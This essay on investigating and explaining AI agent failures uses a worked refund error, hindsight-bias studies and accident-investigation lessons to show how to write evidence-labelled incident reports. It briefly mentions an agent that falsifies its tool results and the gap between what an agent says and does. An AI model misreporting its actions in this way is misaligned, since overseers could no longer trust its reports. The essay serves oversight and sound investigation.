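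> A customer reported that a kettle had arrived damaged. The harness then shortened the context, and the summary used "item" where the customer had said "kettle". The order also contained a laptop. The agent refunded $1,280 for both.

Every sentence in both accounts agrees with the trace. Neither uses the word "because", but readers will infer a cause from each. A manager will rewrite the policy after reading the first account, but have the summariser repaired after reading the second.

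An engineer can't tell from the trace which account is right, because the vague policy and the vague summary were both in the context at step 5. This problem, where the evidence fits more than one explanation, is called underdetermination. To separate the two explanations, an engineer has to change either the policy or the summary and leave the other alone. Restoring the word "kettle" to the summary, with the policy unchanged, cut requests for $1,280 from 19 in 20 to 1 in 20. The matching test keeps "item" in the summary and changes the policy line to "refund the price of each damaged item".

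If the model still requests $1,280 in 17 of 20 calls (a 95% interval of 64% to 95%), the policy account has little support. If it does so in only 2 of 20, either repair would have prevented the overpayment, and the report would have to name both.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) calls for the same kind of evidence from models that explain human decisions. A plausible account counts as an explanation only when evidence distinguishes it from accounts that merely rationalise the decision.

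### Knowing how it ended

Anyone who writes about an incident already knows its outcome. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, measured how knowing an outcome affects judgement. He gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes for each. One group read only the description. Each of four other groups also read that a different one of the outcomes had happened, so three of these groups read something false. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the description.

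Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, compared with 57.2% among those who read that the British had won. The first group gave a Gurkha victory 21.3%, compared with 38.4% among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. In all 24 comparisons across the events, students gave an outcome a higher probability when they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

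The outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. In one version of the experiment, students used a seven-point scale to rate the relevance of the fact that British officers had "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Those who had read of a British victory gave it 5.78, while those who had read of a Gurkha victory gave it 4.11. An investigator who chooses facts for a report makes the same kind of judgement, so knowing the outcome can influence which facts the report includes.

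Asking people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff told 80 other students to answer as if they didn't know it, their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high. Another 94 students guessed how people who didn't know the outcome would answer, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

Later replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12. The size of the bias is uncertain, but the precautions against it take little effort.

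One precaution is to have someone read the trace without its ending. Chaduvula and colleagues did something similar when they hid the outcomes from the AI judge that labelled their runs. A reader of the refund run could stop after step 4 and say whether the summary lacks anything a refund decision would need.

Fischhoff acknowledged that an outcome can teach people something real about how likely it was. Investigators of agents can also check that likelihood by running a step again, which is impossible with a war. The 19 full refunds in 20 calls at step 5 show that the overpayment was likely, given that summary. If only two calls had produced full refunds, a report that made the overpayment look inevitable would have been wrong.

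### Lessons from accident investigation

In 1995 an airliner hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia. The official report attributed the crew's errors partly to haste. It cited the captain's request to "keep the speed up in the descent" and, ten minutes later, a four-second exchange in which the pilots accepted a different runway. Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, objects that the investigators gathered such remarks from more than half an hour of flight, although each had its own context and other things happened in between. The investigators selected remarks that suggested hurry, then used hurry to explain the accident.

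Anyone can search the thousands of entries in an agent's trace for a word such as "bypass" and list the matches together. The list looks like a plan even if the entries come from separate tasks.

Dekker also warns against explaining an action by what people could have done instead. "The model could have asked which item was damaged" suggests a fix but doesn't explain why the model requested $1,280. Listing the information that would have revealed the problem doesn't explain the action either. After the Cali accident, the aircraft's manufacturer listed the instruments that would have shown the aircraft turning off course, but the crew may not have noticed that data, given everything else they were doing.

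His alternative is to ask why an action made sense to the people involved, given their knowledge, goals and limited time. This approach suits agents in one respect, because a good recorder keeps the agent's exact context, whereas investigators have to infer what a pilot was looking at. But it assumes that people don't come to work to do a bad job, which is a poor assumption about an agent that falsifies its tool results. Investigators should reconstruct what information the agent had without presuming that it was trying to do the task properly.

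Another mistake is to describe several components as one actor with a single intention. "The agent decided to refund both items" combines the actions of a summariser, a main model, a harness and a payment tool, and no entry in the trace contains a decision about the laptop. Hugging Face's account of its break-in similarly referred to "the agent" when hundreds of agents had taken part.

The form that investigators fill in can also bias their findings. Accident researchers describe this as "what you look for is what you find". If a form has a box for the agent's mistake, investigators will tend to find a mistake to enter there.

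A better form covers several layers of a failure. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines 22 incidents in which an agent system failed while its automatic indicators showed nothing wrong. Its investigators had to identify a trigger, an amplifier that spread the fault and a "concealer" that hid it, and explain why the failure happened when it did.

In the refund run, the trigger was a context of 6,200 tokens, just over the 6,000 at which the harness may summarise. The $1,500 limit allowed the mistaken refund, and no check compared it with the ticket. The fault occurs only when the context is long, the order has several items and the complaint is about just one of them, so it could have gone unnoticed in shorter tickets for months. People filling in a form with three boxes tend to list three causes, so the form must accept "none found" as an entry.

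### Marking each claim

A writer can make these problems easier to spot by marking every claim with the kind of evidence behind it. Four labels are enough for most of a report:

- "Recorded" means that a reader can find the fact in an entry.
- "Inferred" means that it follows from the links between entries.
- "Tested" means that somebody re-executed a step with and without the suspected cause.
- "Stated" means that it rests on the model's own reasoning text.

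In this form, the refund explanation begins with a one-sentence answer: the shop paid $1,280 instead of $40 because a summary left out which item was damaged.

| Claim | Evidence | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| The customer wrote that a kettle had arrived damaged | Recorded | Ticket, step 1 |
| The order listed a kettle at $40 and a laptop at $1,240 | Recorded | Result of step 2 |
| Summariser 2.3 wrote "item" where the ticket had "kettle" | Recorded | Input and output of step 4 |
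| The ticket could influence step 5 only through this summary | Inferred | Links from the ticket to step 5 |
| The missing word led the model to request $1,280 | Tested | 19 of 20 calls as sent, 1 of 20 with the word restored |
| The policy's wording made little difference to the amount | Tested | 17 of 20 calls with a clearer policy |
| The model applied the policy on damaged goods | Stated | Output of step 5 |
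| The payments service sent $1,280 | Recorded | Result of step 6 |

A recorded entry is the best evidence of what a tool returned but weak evidence of why a model made a choice, so the labels aren't a ranking. A claim that contains wording such as "because", "so" or "led to" can't be marked "recorded", which makes these words worth checking for. The $40 needs separate treatment because it depends on how the shop interprets its own policy. Someone at the shop has to make that judgement and sign it.

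The report should then list the explanations that the investigators rejected, with reasons:

- The model overlooked the word "kettle". The word was not in its context.
- The prices or the addition were wrong. The order lists $40 and $1,240, which add up to $1,280.
- The customer complained about both items. The ticket mentions only the kettle.
- The policy was too vague. A clearer version hardly changed the result.

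Some evidence suggests that comparing candidate explanations helps in finding the correct one. *AbductionBench* (2026) tests how well language models infer explanations from observations. Reasoning that led to correct answers scored 0.62 for how thoroughly it compared the candidates, against 0.52 for reasoning that led to incorrect answers. It also covered more of the observations. These are only associations, and easier problems may allow both a fuller comparison and a correct answer.

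The explanation then states the gaps in the evidence. The record doesn't show why the summariser wrote "item" or why the model didn't ask for clarification. The tests in step 5 don't show how often the summariser makes this mistake. If the supplier adds its own instructions to the context, the shop's record doesn't include them.

The last part lists the information available at each step. At step 4 the summariser had both the ticket and the order, so it could have kept the item's name. At step 5 the main model had two products and one unnamed damaged "item", so it could have detected that something was missing but not worked out which product was meant. At step 6 the payment tool had only an order number and an amount. Listing these inputs keeps readers from blaming the payment tool for not checking a ticket it never received.

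### How much to leave out

Any readable account has to simplify, and a report with eight labelled claims is already more than a customer wants. The letter to the customer can be two sentences: "We refunded $1,280, but the damaged kettle cost $40. Our software lost track of which item you had reported." A detail can be left out if including it wouldn't change what the reader concludes or does. The customer's letter can therefore omit the summariser's version number, but the engineer's copy has to include it. Any account that explains the amount has to mention the laptop.

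A raw trace is selective too, which weakens the opposite objection, that only the trace is honest because every summary adds a point of view. Somebody chose what to record, and if the refund trace lacked step 4, readers would blame a different culprit. Publishing a trace without comment also leaves each reader to build a story from it, knowing the outcome and with no labels to separate fact from inference. If the run was long, few people would read the trace at all.

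A report can make it easy for readers to find the trace entries behind its explanation. Dekker recommends first describing events in the ordinary language of the work, then moving towards general concepts in small steps that others can follow and dispute. A report should therefore present the entry that shows what was missing before it says "the model lost track of the state".

Raza and colleagues propose a "Minimal Explanation Packet", which bundles a summary of the agent's plan with its tool inputs and outputs and hashes of the evidence. Chaduvula and colleagues would add the results of checks, such as whether a replay matched the original, and point out any difference between what the agent said and what it did. Raza and colleagues left testing the packet to future work, so their paper doesn't show that it helps readers reach better conclusions.

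### Explanations written by models

A language model can draft an incident report in seconds, and the draft will usually read well, which makes errors harder to notice. In an example from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test on cloud-computing incidents, the model correctly named the affected feature, file uploads, but blamed a general "backend service, API, or database" issue. The real cause was a changed setting in a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. Automatic scoring based on shared words still rated the answer highly because it repeated phrases such as "file upload". A shop that judged reports by their resemblance to earlier ones would make the same mistake.

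Models also tend to blame the step where the error became visible. *AgentTrace: Causal Graph Tracing for Root Cause Analysis in Deployed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which describes a different tool from the logging package of the same name, asked a model for the earliest cause of each failure and classified 173 wrong answers. In 82 of them (47.4%), the model had picked the step where the error appeared. In the refund run, the equivalent mistake would be to blame the payment at step 6.

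Disagreement between models is an easy way to find failed runs that a person should check. *ReCast* (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to name the step responsible for each of 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766, about half. Two of the three agreed on another 346, and people had to settle the remaining 384. The models can also agree on the wrong step, so this method won't catch every mistake.

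A low error rate per sentence can still spoil many reports. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) checked 77,272 claims in 1,440 memos written by models. The sources refuted fewer than 2% of the claims, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one refuted claim. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a report of n claims is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

where e is the error rate per claim. At e = 1.5%, a report with 12 claims has a 17% chance of containing an error. Incident reports may have a different rate from investment memos, but the arithmetic is a good reason to check claims one by one.

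Outcomes can mislead models too. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 models records of runs in which an agent had chosen the more reliable of two tools and the tool had failed by chance. Each model wrote a lesson from the run. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson, along with the full success record of both tools, and chose a tool for the next run. These sessions picked the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson.

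The effect was much smaller when the record included a statement that failures were independent. Without that information, a recent failure might reasonably suggest a new fault. Models also differed, and for five of the 11, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, any effect was below the study's threshold of 10 percentage points.

Telling the writer to judge the decision only by what was known before the outcome reduced the average rate to 7.5%. A different instruction, worded the same for successes and failures, let the writer say that nothing needed to change and reduced the rate to 3.1%. An incident template should therefore let the writer conclude that a step was sound. This matters especially if the agent will read the report later, because a wrong explanation can then cause another failure.

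*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti et al., 2026) describes a method meant to prevent unsupported claims by building a structured report before any prose. The method breaks the user's goal into requirements. At each step, a model judges whether the agent acted as if a requirement was settled and whether the trace contains evidence for it. The model must cite a passage in the trace for every "yes". A second stage turns the result into a narrative that includes any mismatches. Human and AI judges both rated these narratives more complete and more faithful to the trace than those a model wrote after simply reading the trace.

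For the refund run, the method could flag that the agent acted as if the laptop was damaged with no evidence for it. But it accepts the agent's own reflections as a kind of evidence, so if the model had written "both items arrived damaged", the method could label the refund "self grounded" and treat it as consistent. The table above would mark the same sentence "stated". The method also doesn't re-execute anything, so it can find an unsupported action but can't establish its cause.

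If a model writes the first draft, it can fill in the table before it writes any prose. Software can then check that each quoted passage exists, and a person can check whether the passage supports the claim. *AgentHallu* (2026) provides a scale for grading the draft against a known answer. The lowest grade is for a draft with invented evidence. The second lowest is for one that identifies a real error but at too late a step, such as the model's error at step 5, and the third lowest is for one with the right step but the wrong cause. A draft that attributes the failure to step 4 losing the laptop's price would get the third lowest grade, and an engineer who relied on it would go to the right component but fix the wrong thing.
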